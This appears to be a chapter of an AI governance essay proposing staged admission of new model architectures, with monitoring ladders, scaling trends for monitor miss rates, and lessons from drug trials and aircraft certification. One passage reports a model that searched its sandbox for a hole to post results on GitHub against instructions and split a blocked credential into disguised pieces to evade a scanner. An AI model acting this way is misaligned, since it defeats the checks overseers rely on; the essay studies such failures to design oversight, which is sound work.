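The limit on using provisional models for AI research matters most for staged admission, because it stops one bad design choice from spreading to later models. In *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, Westover (2026) suggests an industry-wide stopgap that would bar companies from using models less than six months old for AI research. A narrower rule could bar only models with provisional designs. It would still be a burden, because companies want to use their newest models for this work.

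Some limits would be specific to the design. A reviewer could fix the number of loops, or require the developer to store the vectors that a latent reasoning model passes between steps, so that better tools could read them later. If each vector has 8,192 numbers at two bytes each, 1,000 latent steps produce about 16 megabytes per answer, compared with a few kilobytes for written reasoning of the same length. A company could easily keep the 160 gigabytes or so produced by 10,000 answers a day, but 100 million answers a day would produce about 1.6 million gigabytes, so complete records are much more practical during limited use.

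### An illustrative ladder

This ladder is invented, as are its numbers. It could apply to the looped 48-layer design described earlier.

| Stage and limits | Evidence needed to enter | Monitoring | What sends the design back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small research models: up to 30 billion parameters, no network access | A depth calculation and a written plan that fixes tests and margins | Stored transcripts and internal states; tool checks at every size | Tools that misread the model even after refitting, or a trend that points to failure at larger sizes |
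| Near-frontier prototype: no more capable than the best public model of six months ago, isolated from the internet | Causal tests of the tools on small models; a trend that predicts a pass | Automatic monitoring of every run, with staff ready to stop it | Results outside the predicted range, or an attempt to leave the sandbox |
| Restricted internal use: 50 staff, 200 copies, no work on successors or safety tools | A pass in the matched comparison at this size; a rehearsed shutdown | Automatic review of whole sessions; people read every serious alert and a random sample | A serious failure that the monitors missed |
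| Selected outside users: 20 organisations, listed tasks only | Three months and 100,000 tasks of internal use; new tests based on the failures found | The same automatic review, plus incident reports from users | More serious failures than on the reference design, or loss of access to monitoring records |
| Full admission: the same conditions as other permitted designs | Repeated comparisons at full size, including after heavy reinforcement learning | Normal monitoring, with scheduled repeats of the tool tests | Tools that fall below the required standard |

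The early stages should take little time and money so that companies are willing to try new designs. METR's *AI Safety Framework for Pre-Frontier AI*, a template for companies whose models are behind the leading ones, starts with inexpensive preliminary tests. Prototypes need closer scrutiny, even if the company never plans to release them. Redwood Research notes that a company loses less by abandoning a hard-to-monitor architecture early in research.

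OpenAI followed a similar order in August 2026, though its concern was cybersecurity rather than architecture. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published on 18 August, said the company was holding back its largest planned reinforcement learning run while it used smaller runs to study its models' behaviour and check its safeguards. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), the company restarted a large run under new requirements ten days later but still held back some smaller experimental runs.

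When a design fails at one stage, the cause should determine how far back it goes. If the model escapes through a fault in the sandbox, the developer should pause, repair the fault and check whether the reference model would have escaped through it too. If an interpretability tool gave a false reading, the design should return to a size at which researchers can find out why. Moving the design back one stage after every failure would be simpler, but the developer might end up testing the wrong thing.

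The ladder could also discourage honest testing, because a developer that loses months whenever a model misbehaves has a reason to avoid the tests most likely to provoke misbehaviour. Westover makes a similar objection to rules that block dangerous deployments. The entry requirements should therefore include difficult tests, and a failure in a well-contained test should count as information about the design, with no extra penalty for finding it.

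### From small models to large ones

Small models can pass safety tests because they are too weak to exploit a design's flaws. A looped model might need a certain level of skill to plan anything harmful within its loops, and a small one may never reach that level. Large models also tend to get more reinforcement learning, which can change how they use their internal vectors. The direction of an effect can also change with size, as it did with safety training on the Ouro models.

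A better test is to train both designs at several sizes and compare the trends. In this invented example, each size is three times the previous one, and the table shows the percentage of planted misbehaviour that a monitor misses.

| Parameters | Reference design | Looped design | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 4.0 | 4.0 | 0.0 |
| 3 billion | 4.4 | 5.0 | 0.6 |
| 9 billion | 4.8 | 6.2 | 1.4 |
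| 27 billion | 5.3 | 7.8 | 2.5 |
| 81 billion (projected) | 5.9 | 9.8 | 3.9 |
| 243 billion (projected) | 6.4 | 12.2 | 5.8 |

With a permitted loss of 5 percentage points, the looped design passes at every size tested but would fail at 243 billion parameters. The projection assumes that the share missed follows

m(N) = m<sub>0</sub> × (N/N<sub>0</sub>)<sup>b</sup>,

where N is the number of parameters, m<sub>0</sub> is the share missed at a starting size N<sub>0</sub>, and b is the rate of growth. Here b is about 0.09 for the reference design and 0.20 for the looped one, so each tripling in size multiplies the share missed by 1.10 and 1.25 respectively.

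Suppose the four measurements, which cannot fix that rate exactly, are compatible with anything from 1.15 to 1.35 per tripling in size for the looped design. At 81 billion parameters, the monitor would then miss between 9.0 and 10.5 per cent, at most 4.6 percentage points more than on the reference. At 243 billion, it would miss between 10.3 and 14.2 per cent, which is 3.9 to 7.8 points more. The developer could reasonably build the 81-billion model, but the evidence would not yet support building a larger one. After testing the 81-billion model, the developer would fit the trend again.

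The developer should write down its prediction before training each larger model. If the result falls outside the predicted range, the trend is unreliable and the design should stay at that size until someone can explain the discrepancy. This can easily happen, as it did with GPT-6 Astra, whose measured ability without written reasoning was well above the informal projection from earlier models.

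A finished model also differs from a small one in more than size. Researchers could take a model of fixed size and vary the amount of reinforcement learning, the number of loops or the length of its tasks. They could also fine-tune small models to hide their reasoning, to see whether a skilled model could exploit the design. These experiments would catch some sudden changes that a smooth curve misses. They couldn't rule out a new ability that appears only at full scale, so the staged testing continues into real use.

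### Two staged releases

On 5 October 2026, Utah began a pilot in which an AI system from Nolla Health issues new acne prescriptions without a doctor's visit. According to *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*, published that month by Becker's Hospital Review, a physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients. For patients 101 to 500, the physician reviews decisions after they are made, and then checks a weekly sample for later patients. The system can choose only from a short list of treatments applied to the skin.

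Requiring a set number of cases ensures that a stage produces some evidence, whereas a fixed period might pass with hardly any use. But AI agents can complete 500 tasks in minutes, so a stage for a new architecture would also need a minimum period. It would need far more than 500 cases too, because even if none of the 500 had a serious error, the true rate of serious errors could plausibly be as high as about 0.6 per cent.

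The Utah model works partly because a doctor can judge a prescription without knowing how the software chose it. But someone reviewing an agent's code might approve a harmless-looking change that was one step in a longer plan. A model that knew when the close review ended could also behave well only until then. Reviewers could keep the schedule secret and fully examine a random sample of later sessions, including the model's stored internal states.

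In April 2026, Anthropic restricted access to Claude Mythos Preview because of a leap in the model's hacking ability. It limited users rather than cases, giving selected organisations access through Project Glasswing so that they could secure their software. On 9 June it released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, for general use. Anthropic explained in *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* that safeguards sent some requests to a weaker model.

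*Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?*, a review by the research group Epoch AI that June, found that the model's ability to exploit software flaws was about seven months ahead of the trend, but the practical gain in finding flaws was unclear. The restriction gave defenders early use of the model, but organisations chosen to fix software may not be the best ones to test whether safety tools work. For a provisional design, a developer should choose at least some outside users able and willing to investigate strange behaviour.

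Utah was checking medical decisions and Anthropic was limiting a dangerous skill. Neither release tested an architecture, and both could have followed the same schedule with any other. Setting limits in advance still carries over to admitting new architectures, as does Anthropic's use of a weaker model as a fallback. A model with a permitted architecture could handle any request beyond what reviewers had approved for the provisional architecture.

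### Why internal use needs limits too

Internal use lets a company gather evidence about a model while only its own staff can use it, but the model can still affect outsiders. In July 2026, OpenAI agents undergoing an internal cybersecurity test compromised the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* reports that Anthropic and Meta have also disclosed cases in which models reached real organisations during evaluations.

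Staff may also give a model access to things no customer would get, such as unreleased code, research computers and the systems that train its successors. For a new architecture, this could be the most dangerous stage of admission.

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a separate case that resembles a successful provisional stage. OpenAI gave staff limited access to a model built to work alone for long periods. In one evaluation, OpenAI told it to speed up the training of a small language model and post the results only on Slack, the company's internal messaging service. The public benchmark's instructions, however, said to submit results on GitHub, a site for sharing code. Earlier models had given up on this step, but this one spent an hour looking for a hole in its sandbox, found one and posted its results on GitHub.

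Another time, a security scanner detected a login credential and blocked the model. The model split the credential into two disguised pieces and rebuilt it while the program ran. Each action could look acceptable alone, so a monitor that judged actions one at a time might have missed their combined effect.

OpenAI paused access, turned the failures into new tests, trained the model to remember instructions over long tasks, and built a monitor that follows a whole session and can pause it. It then replayed a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehaviour, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be low-severity. It restored limited access and, several weeks later, had seen no serious circumvention.

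The replay is weaker evidence than it looks, because OpenAI built the safeguards in response to the same failures. Repairing known failures one by one can also leave the underlying tendency in place. A provisional design that returns after a pause should therefore be tested in some situations that the developer did not use for the repair.

By September, OpenAI required more checks, which the system card for GPT-6 Astra describes. A model has to pass alignment evaluations before internal use, then go through a period of restricted access before staff can use it more widely as a coding agent. Monitors cover all use with tools and alert people who can stop the work. OpenAI paused any work that did not yet comply. eWeek puts the extra computing cost of such monitoring during development at 20 per cent.

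These rules depend largely on what a model can do. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* requires safeguards during development once a model reaches the Critical capability level, regardless of release plans. A model with an unvetted architecture might need those safeguards earlier, because low test scores are less reassuring when nobody knows how to draw out the model's full ability.

### A safety case before training

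*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) ties a safety case to deployment in a given context, so each stage would need a new version of the case. For example, an argument that relies on 50 trained staff noticing problems would not hold for a release to 20 outside organisations.

OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) extends the idea to training by calling for structured safety documentation before a company continues any frontier reinforcement learning run. It sets a long-term aim of full safety cases as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power.

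卜's *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a Chinese news report on the guidelines, explains that the documentation should cover alignment training, containment and monitoring. Someone from another team looks for weaknesses in the argument and writes a dissent report, which the training team has to answer. Training pauses automatically if nobody acknowledges a high-priority alert in time. The company also needs a plan for pausing every affected run if a new problem, such as a security flaw, undermines the argument.

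Under staged admission, the documentation would also list the tools the argument relies on and the evidence that each works on this design at this size. For example, if researchers later found that the logit lens gave misleading results on the looped layers, any argument that depended on it would fail and the pause would follow automatically. Without the list, staff might spend weeks debating whether the finding mattered.

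A pause also has to take effect quickly. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, sets out separate safeguards for research, internal deployment and external deployment. According to a Japanese report, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), training takes place without an internet connection, and work stops automatically if monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet. The report also describes a mechanism for research work that halts the model's output within 35 seconds of an instruction. The time it takes to notice a problem will usually matter more than those 35 seconds, especially with a design whose reasoning the monitor cannot read.

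Westover objects that nobody yet knows how to make a convincing case that a dangerously capable model is safe. Reviewers would have to rely on judgement under commercial pressure, so companies might carry on much as before "with a stamp of approval". He also compares waiting for a dangerous deployment to driving towards a cliff and trusting the brakes to work near the edge.

Starting the ladder with small models partly answers the comparison with the cliff, because the developer has to stop and test long before the largest training run. It doesn't answer the main objection, because somebody still has to decide when to move from a 27-billion-parameter model to a frontier model, where a weak argument does more harm. Westover also notes that thieves could steal a company's methods even if it deployed nothing. Anyone who stole the methods for a provisional architecture could use them without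 the ladder's limits, so security has to improve before the later stages.

### Withdrawing a design

Stopping a model gets harder as customers build products around it and engineers design chips for it. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* reports that companies' safety frameworks set conditions for halting development and deployment. A plan for staged admission should also specify in advance what happens to everything that depends on the halted model.

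The developer could keep a model with an already permitted design ready to replace the provisional one, and rehearse the switch regularly. This is only realistic if the fallback is good enough to use. If the developer stops improving it, the gap between the two models grows each year, and so does the pressure to keep the provisional design regardless of the test results. A rule could require the fallback to stay within, say, six months of the provisional model's ability. Developing both models would be expensive, which is a good reason to keep the provisional period short.

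How the developer should treat a successor depends on what the failed model contributed to it. If the successor uses the same architecture, the developer should stop it too. If it uses a permitted design but learned from the failed model's text or grades, the developer would need to test it again and perhaps retrain it from a version saved before the exposure. If the failed model contributed only code or research ideas, a human review might be enough.

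To do any of this, the company must know where the model's work was used. 凤凰网's *OpenAI提出前沿AI训练安全指导原则* (2026), another Chinese report on OpenAI's guidelines, says that training systems should make it easy to find every downstream use of a misaligned model, such as generating data or grading. If each model helps produce three others before anyone finds the fault, three generations contain 3 + 9 + 27 = 39 affected models. Barring provisional models from work on successors avoids most of this problem.

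Some effects of provisional use cannot be undone. When OpenAI's long-running model posted its results on GitHub, the company quickly closed the submission, but other participants had already seen the method. OpenAI says that six successive record-setting entries later cited it, including one from Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7.

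## What drug approval and aircraft certification teach

Drug and aircraft regulators have approved products in stages for decades. They start with limited exposure, allow more as evidence builds up, and sometimes withdraw a product already in wide use. Their failures are at least as useful as their successes for planning the admission of new AI architectures, because several involved products that passed a test that did not match the conditions of real use.

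### The phases of a drug trial

In the United States, a company must show the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) that a new drug is safe and effective before selling it. *Certified Safe* (2024), a proposal for licensing advanced AI, recounts how this requirement came about. In 1937 a company sold a liquid medicine for strep throat after checking only its flavour, appearance and fragrance. The medicine contained a poison used as antifreeze, and more than 100 people died. Congress began requiring evidence of safety the next year, but it gave the FDA only 60 days to refuse a drug. In 1962, after thalidomide had caused birth defects, mostly abroad, Congress extended this to 180 days and also required trials showing that a drug works.

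A deadline for refusing a drug favours the applicant, because the drug goes on sale if the reviewers run out of time. Staged admission would instead keep a design outside the permitted set until somebody finished reviewing it.

The FDA's *Step 3*, a guide to clinical research, describes the current process. Before giving a drug to anyone, the developer submits animal data, manufacturing information and a plan for the trial. The FDA has 30 days to let the trial begin or put it on hold. Later trials enroll more people.

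| Phase | Main purpose | People | Length | Drugs that move on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Find tolerable doses and immediate side effects | 20 to 100 | Several months | About 70% |
| 2 | Collect more safety data and plan the larger trials | Up to several hundred | Several months to 2 years | About 33% |
| 3 | Show a benefit and find rarer side effects | 300 to 3,000 | 1 to 4 years | 25 to 30% |
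| 4 | Monitor the drug after approval | Several thousand | | |

Multiplying the shares gives 0.70 × 0.33 × 0.25 to 0.30, so only about 6 or 7 per cent of the drugs that enter phase 1 get through all three phases. Drug companies plan for this by testing many candidates. A refusal would do more harm to an AI developer that has staked its next big model on one new design, so the developer will press reviewers harder for approval. Automated search could help by supplying many candidate architectures, most of which the developer could drop while the models were still small.

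The fourth phase exists because even 3,000 patients are too few to reveal rare harms. By the rule of three, a side effect that none of them suffers could still affect about 1 patient in 1,000. Still, a drug trial is more informative than an AI test of the same size, because patients have different bodies, whereas repeated runs of one model share the same weights. A model may also behave differently when it is being observed, which is not a concern with a drug.

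### Why the first dose goes to one person

In March 2006, six healthy volunteers in London received TGN1412, an antibody that the company TeGenero had designed to adjust the immune system gently. *Duff reports on clinical trial safety* (Wilkinson, 2006) describes how the drug, which had passed the standard preclinical tests, sent the volunteers' immune systems into overload. They suffered multiple organ failure, and the damage was so severe that fingers and toes had to be amputated.

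The trial staff had given the doses about ten minutes apart, so all six volunteers had the drug in their blood before anyone knew how the first would react. An expert group led by Gordon Duff made 22 recommendations, and staff in trials of high-risk drugs now usually dose one person first, then wait before dosing the next. The group also wanted the starting dose to reflect the smallest amount likely to have any effect in people, not just the largest amount animals had tolerated.

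Animal tests had given no warning. The volunteers received about a five-hundredth of a dose that monkeys had tolerated, and the receptor that the drug binds to is almost identical in both species. Researchers later found that one type of immune cell carries this receptor in humans but not in the monkeys.

Someone comparing AI architectures could make the same mistake. A tool that reads a layer correctly in Gemma 4 may misread the same layer in DiffusionGemma, even though the two models share a transformer. Shared components are a reason to expect a tool to transfer, but only a test on the complete new system can establish that it does.

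Staggered exposure would be easy with AI. A developer could start one copy of a provisional model and examine its work before starting a hundred more. Deciding how long to wait would be harder. The drug TGN1412 made its first recipients ill within hours, but a model might fail only on a task lasting several days, or behave well until it has an opportunity to misbehave that short tasks never offer.

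The Duff group also called for independent experts to advise before regulators approve a high-risk trial, and for extra caution when a risky drug is given to a distinct new population, according to the trade publication Applied Clinical Trials. Both recommendations would carry over to AI. Moving a system from writing code to running laboratory equipment could count as giving a drug to a new population, even if reviewers had already seen months of good behaviour.

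### Approving a drug on a substitute measure

The benefits of some drugs take years to appear. Since 1992 the FDA has been able to give accelerated approval to drugs for serious diseases based on a surrogate, a measurement reasonably likely to predict whether patients will benefit. Tumour shrinkage, for example, may be used to predict longer survival. The company then has to confirm the benefit in further trials, and the FDA can withdraw approval if those trials don't show it.

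Aducanumab, an Alzheimer's drug from Biogen, became the most disputed case. It clearly removed amyloid plaques, the protein deposits found in patients' brains, but it was much less clear whether it slowed the disease. One of two large trials suggested a small benefit at a high dose, and the other did not. Ten of the FDA's eleven outside advisers voted that the favourable trial was not adequate evidence of effectiveness, and the eleventh was uncertain. The FDA approved the drug anyway in June 2021 because it removed plaques, and three advisers resigned. Biogen had until 2030 to finish a confirmatory trial, but in 2024 it gave up the drug and ended the trial early.

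Plaque removal had some value as a surrogate. Lecanemab, another antibody that removes amyloid, slowed decline modestly in a large trial, and the FDA gave it full approval in 2023. But plaque removal alone could not establish how much a particular drug would help.

Opaque serial depth is also a surrogate, because it measures the longest chain of hidden reasoning a design allows, not whether a model uses that reasoning for anything dangerous. Training can increase hidden reasoning without changing depth. Reviewers therefore have good reason to start a review when the figure is high, but little reason to end one just because it is low. The same caution applies to controllability and refusal rates.

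The aducanumab case also suggests that provisional admissions need deadlines. If an admission stays valid until a reviewer cancels it, the developer has little reason to hurry with the confirming tests. If it instead lapsed after, say, six months unless the developer supplied those tests, the consequences of delay would fall on the developer, who can end it.

The moral argument for accelerated approval is weaker for AI than for drugs. A dying patient who takes an unproven drug bears most of the risk and might benefit. *Certified Safe* points out that the large-scale risks of AI fall on the whole population, while developers collect most of the rewards. A company that wants to use a new architecture early is therefore asking other people to accept part of the risk.

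### Approving the measuring tool itself

The FDA can also qualify a measuring tool separately from any drug. Whoever proposes the tool has to define its context of use, meaning what it measures, in whom, and which decision the result may support. Once a tool is qualified, any drug developer can rely on it within that context without proving its value again. This process is probably the closest existing match to validating a safety tool on an AI architecture.

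Tests for kidney damage are a good example. In 2008 the FDA accepted seven proteins in urine as signs of drug-induced kidney injury in rats. Using such tests in people required new evidence, and the agency did not qualify a panel for that until 2018. The panel of six included some of the same proteins, and it was qualified only for early trials in healthy volunteers, alongside the traditional measures.

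An equivalent statement for an AI tool might allow a particular lens, refitted after each loop, to be used as evidence that a looped transformer of up to 30 billion parameters is not pursuing a planted goal. It might also rule out using the lens as the only evidence, and restrict the qualification to at most four loops and a stated amount of reinforcement learning. These limits are invented, but a statement with such limits would be far more useful than a general claim that "interpretability works" on looped models.

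Judging tools separately would have practical advantages too. Several developers could share the cost of validating a tool, and reviewers could reach a decision when no finished product depended on it. But the validation could go out of date, because a model's internal vectors may not survive the next round of training, whereas human kidneys will work in much the same way in ten years. Training against the tool could even teach a model to produce reassuring readings. Qualifications for AI tools would need short expiry dates, and reviewers would have to ask whether the developer had trained on the tool's output.

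### Type certificates and special conditions

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) approves each new aircraft design. A manufacturer proposes a new model and agrees with the agency on ground and flight tests. If the design passes, the FAA issues a type certificate, and the manufacturer can build aircraft to that design.

This resembles admission to a permitted set, but the FAA also has a power that especially suits new architectures. Its general rules reflect the aircraft that existed when officials wrote them. Under section 21.16 of the Code of Federal Regulations (2014), the agency prescribes special conditions when those rules lack adequate safety standards "because of a novel or unusual design feature". The agency uses this power regularly. FAA's *Special Conditions* (2026), for instance, set requirements for non-rechargeable lithium batteries on modified Boeing 757s.

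Special conditions aim for a level of safety equivalent to the existing standards. A reviewer of AI designs could work the same way, applying the usual tests to the whole model and adding requirements for whatever is new. For a looped transformer, the added requirements might include reading the state between loops and testing refusals at every loop count. This would avoid writing a new rulebook for each design, but it depends on someone foreseeing how the new feature could fail and choosing a test that would reveal it.

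### The Boeing 787's batteries

Boeing applied for a type certificate for the 787 in March 2003 and later told the FAA that it would use large lithium-ion batteries. The FAA's *Special Conditions* (2007) acknowledged "limited experience" with such batteries in commercial aviation and set nine requirements. The second required the design to prevent self-sustaining, uncontrolled increases in temperature or pressure, known as thermal runaway, which can spread from one battery cell to the next.

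The FAA had therefore identified the danger more than five years before the batteries failed. It certified the 787 in August 2011. On 7 January 2013 a battery caught fire in a 787 parked in Boston, and nine days later another battery failed in flight over Japan. The FAA then grounded the US 787 fleet.

The National Transportation Safety Board, an independent agency that investigates accidents, traced how this happened. According to its report *Auxiliary Power Unit Battery Fire* (2014), Boeing had estimated that a cell would vent about once in 10 million flight hours. The fleet had flown less than 52,000 hours when the second failure occurred. If the estimate had been right, the chance of two or more failures by then would have been about 1 in 74,000.

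The estimate came from about 14,000 industrial cells by the same manufacturer, none of which had failed. The manufacturer applied that record to the new aircraft cells without comparing how customers used the industrial cells with how an aircraft would use the new ones.

Boeing also relied on a single test from November 2006, in which the battery's manufacturer drove a steel nail into one cell to cause an internal short circuit. The cell smoked but its neighbours did not fail, so Boeing concluded that a short circuit would stay within one cell. The NTSB's *Safety Recommendation* (2014) explains that the test was misleading because the manufacturer used a preproduction battery that was not electrically grounded, as it would be on the aircraft, and ran the test well below the battery's maximum operating temperature.

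When the investigators repeated the experiment at that maximum, 70°C, the failure spread to every cell. In another test, at an ordinary temperature, they grounded the battery. The failure stayed within one cell, but a large current surged through the ground wire and electrical arcing damaged the case. Neither test reproduced all the damage seen in Boston. FlightGlobal reports that Japanese investigators could not pinpoint the cause of the second failure, and that they too called for tests that simulate the battery's actual installation.

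An AI developer could repeat this error by testing a monitor on a model that answers isolated questions, then deploying the model as an agent with tools, memory and hundreds of copies. Even if each part passed its own test, the interaction between them might cause a failure. Admission tests should therefore use the whole system under its hardest permitted settings, including the highest loop count and the longest tasks.

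There was also a gap between the written condition and the tests used to show it was met. Boeing and FAA representatives testified that they had read the second requirement as covering only venting with smoke and fire, and had believed only overcharging could cause the runaway it described. Their certification plan therefore included no test that forced an internal short circuit. The FAA's guidance to its staff did not make clear how to match each special condition to a particular test or report. For AI, a condition such as "reasoning between loops must be monitorable" would need to be matched to an agreed test, with a description of what result would count as failure.

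Researchers outside aviation, working on car batteries, had found as early as 2000 that an internal short circuit could spread from cell to cell. The NTSB recommended that the FAA set up panels of independent experts early when evaluating new technology, because manufacturers have to settle their designs years before certification ends. A reviewer of AI architectures might similarly ask researchers who study latent reasoning to propose the tests before the developer chooses a design for its next large model.

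To return the 787 to service, Boeing modified the battery, enclosed it in stainless steel and added a duct that carries smoke out of the aircraft. Engineers could make another battery failure much less harmful without knowing exactly what had started each of the first two. Containment can also help when nobody understands why a model misbehaves. It is less dependable for AI, though, because a model, unlike a battery fire, could search for weaknesses in its containment.

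### How twin-engine aircraft earned longer routes

For many years US airlines could not fly twin-engine aircraft on routes that went more than 60 minutes from a suitable airport, in case one engine failed. The FAA relaxed this limit in stages. The dates up to 2000 come from the FAA's *Extended Operations (ETOPS) of Multi-Engine Airplanes* (2007), and the later ones from the magazine Airways.

| Year | Maximum flying time from an airport | Where or for whom |
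|---|---|---|
| Before 1977 | 60 minutes | General rule for twin-engine airliners |
| 1977 | 75 minutes | Caribbean routes |
| 1985 | 120 minutes | Approved aircraft and airlines, partly to allow flights to Europe |
| 1988 | 180 minutes | Aircraft and airlines with a stronger record |
| 2000 | 207 minutes | North Pacific, when conditions ruled out a normal 180-minute flight |
| 2009 | 240 minutes | First approval, for the Airbus A330 |
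| 2011 | 330 minutes | A Boeing design with General Electric engines |

Under the FAA's 1988 guidance, a combination of aircraft and engine normally needed 250,000 engine-hours of service before the agency would evaluate it. A combination with about 0.05 engine shutdowns per 1,000 engine-hours could be approved for routes up to 120 minutes from a suitable airport if the manufacturer had a list of corrections that would lower the rate to 0.02. After a year at 120 minutes, it could qualify for 180. The airline also needed a year of its own experience at each step. The FAA continued to track shutdowns across the world fleet and could withdraw its approval if the rate rose too far.

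A rough calculation explains why these rates were good enough. Let r be the shutdown rate per engine-hour, T the length of the flight and t the longest diversion. If engines fail independently, the chance of losing one and then the other before landing is at most about

2T × r × t × r.

On a ten-hour flight with a three-hour diversion and a shutdown rate of 0.00002 per engine-hour, the chance that both engines shut down independently is 20 × 0.00002 × 3 × 0.00002, or about 1 in 42 million flights. If 1 shutdown in 100 had a cause that also stopped the other engine, such as a mechanic making the same mistake on both, the chance of losing both would rise to about 1 in 250,000. The FAA requires special procedures for maintenance on both engines, which reduce this risk.

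The second calculation fits AI systems much better, because copies of a model share every flaw in its weights, and a monitor built from the same model may share its blind spots.

Under this scheme, extended flights by twin-engine aircraft grew from fewer than 1,000 a month in 1985 to more than 1,000 a day in 2004, while the engine shutdown rate fell by more than half, according to the FAA. DeSantis (2013), in *Engines Turn or Passengers Swim*, found that no such flight had been lost to a danger the rules were meant to address. He credits this record to a technically skilled regulator and manufacturers with a strong interest in safety. Longer routes were worth billions, so airlines and manufacturers had a reason to make engines more reliable. AI developers might respond the same way if a good record with a provisional design earned them permission to run more copies or a larger model.

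That incentive works only if people can count the failures. Pilots notice when an engine stops, but a model's sabotage goes unrecorded if no monitor catches it, so the worst monitor may produce the record with the fewest failures. A service record for an architecture would therefore have to include tests with planted failures, to estimate how many real ones the developer is likely to be missing.

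Boeing did not want to wait years for the 777 to build up a record, and the FAA created a faster route called early ETOPS. The company had to show that the 777 was free of the design flaws found in earlier aircraft and run demanding tests on the ground and in the air. The FAA approved the aircraft for 180 minutes in 1995, before it had carried passengers. But DeSantis reports that United Airlines voluntarily kept to 120 minutes for the first few months to reassure its pilots, and European regulators also began with that limit.

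In March 2003 a United 777 lost an engine over the Pacific and flew for 177 minutes on the other before landing safely in Hawaii.

DeSantis argues that early ETOPS worked because new jet engines had entered service many times before, so engineers knew which problems to test for. The 787's battery had no such history in large airliners, yet the aircraft entered service with a 180-minute certification. He concludes that regulators should apply the principles behind ETOPS to novel technology generally. For AI, this suggests two routes to admission. A modest variation on a well-studied design could qualify through tests based on known failures, while a design with a new way of passing information would have to build a track record slowly, whatever its test scores.

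In 2007 the FAA extended many of the requirements to passenger aircraft with three or four engines on the most remote routes. Operators objected that they had flown safely for 35 years without such rules. The agency replied that fires and medical emergencies can force any aircraft to divert, and that airlines were flying over more remote areas with fewer usable airports. It exempted cargo flights on aircraft with more than two engines from most of the rule and gave manufacturers eight years before new ones needed the design approval. Just as scrutiny of the new design exposed weaknesses in the old one, tests written for looped or diffusion models may expose problems in ordinary transformers. A similar delay would be one way to apply those tests without halting all developers at once.

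### The 737 MAX and the familiar name

Boeing had the 737 MAX certified as a new version of an aircraft that first flew in 1967. The MAX's larger engines sat further forward and changed how it handled, so Boeing added software called MCAS that could push the nose down automatically. Boeing wanted pilots to be able to move to the MAX without simulator training, and it persuaded the FAA to leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual.

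Late in development, Boeing made the software much more powerful and let it act at low speeds. Key FAA staff did not learn the full extent of the change. The final version relied on one sensor at a time, and faulty readings contributed to two crashes, in October 2018 and March 2019, which killed 346 people. After the first crash, FAA analysts estimated that without a fix, the worldwide fleet could have about 15 more crashes over its lifetime. The agency warned pilots but let the MAX keep flying while Boeing worked on the software. After the second crash, it grounded the plane for 20 months.

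Calling each new version a 737 directed attention to how it differed from the previous model, and each generation's differences had looked manageable. An AI developer could describe a looped model as the same transformer with one setting changed. That description may be accurate, as a similar description of the 737 MAX was, and still hide a change in how the whole system behaves. A review triggered by the total change across versions would help, as would a rule that reopens the review if the developer strengthens a feature after reviewers have examined it, for example by raising the number of loops from two to four.

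Boeing employees whom the FAA had authorised to act on its behalf did much of the checking on the MAX, and similar representatives had worked on the 787's certification. Delegation is hard to avoid because the people who best understand a new design usually work for the company building it, and the NTSB accepts that the FAA has to rely on manufacturers' expertise. But the company's managers decide those employees' pay and promotion, and Boeing stood to lose sales if the review took too long. At a minimum, a reviewer of AI designs should check the newest features itself and delegate the familiar ones.

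Investigators worked out the role of MCAS fairly quickly because flight recorders had preserved the sensor readings and the software's commands, and engineers understood both. Recordings of a model's internal states might be just as complete, but nobody might be able to interpret them. An AI regulator could then know that a design had failed but not whether the architecture, the training or the prompt caused the failure.

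### An approval scheme for frontier AI

*Certified Safe* adapts the FAA's process to AI models. Any model that a company plans to train with more than a set amount of computing power would need approval at several points:

1. Before training, the company would apply for a Training Authorization, giving details of the model, a timetable, expected abilities and agreed security measures.
2. During training, the regulator would list the requirements for deployment, and the company would plan an experiment to meet each one.
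3. After training, the company would run the experiments and the regulator would check the results.
4. An approved model would receive a deployment card stating how the company may use it and which safety measures must continue.

The scheme starts before training because a company could use a dangerous model internally, or thieves could steal it, long before any public release. Staged admission would fit into the first step, when the regulator could check whether the proposed architecture was in the permitted set and, if it was not, authorise only a small model with special conditions.

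*Certified Safe* is optimistic about approval regulation partly because AI developers follow a standard process and few companies can afford to build the most capable models. The first reason was stronger in 2024, when every leading model was a transformer. New architectures weaken it because experiments written for ordinary transformers may not suit a model that reasons in vectors. They also make computing power a poorer guide to which models need review. *Certified Safe* lists the computing-power threshold among its five main challenges, along with companies deploying models without permission, the regulatory burden on American innovation, and the difficulty of writing adequate requirements and devising reliable experiments to test them.

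The last two are the hardest. Aircraft engineers know a great deal about what keeps an aeroplane in the air, yet the 787's flawed battery still passed certification. Nobody has comparable knowledge of what makes an AI model safe. *Certified Safe* argues that agencies, companies and researchers should start improving evaluations and drafting the requirements now, so that a regulator can use them later. That is sensible, but early approvals would still rest on tests much weaker than the FAA's.

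Drug approval and aircraft certification are also slow compared with the rate at which AI agents can produce new architectures. The 787 took more than eight years from application to certificate, and the three phases of drug trials can take seven, while AI agents can produce dozens of architectures in a single study. Automated tests could keep up with some of this. Reviewing tools separately from models would save time, and refusing most candidates early would save more.

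Aviation and medicine also improved largely by learning from disasters. The FAA wrote its rules for nickel-cadmium batteries in the 1970s after a rise in battery fires, and the main American drug laws followed the elixir sulfanilamide deaths of 1937 and the thalidomide births. Those disasters were terrible but limited, and regulators were still in charge and could respond. If an AI system built on an unvetted design escaped human control, nobody could count on being able to correct the rules afterwards.

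## Who decides, and on whose evidence

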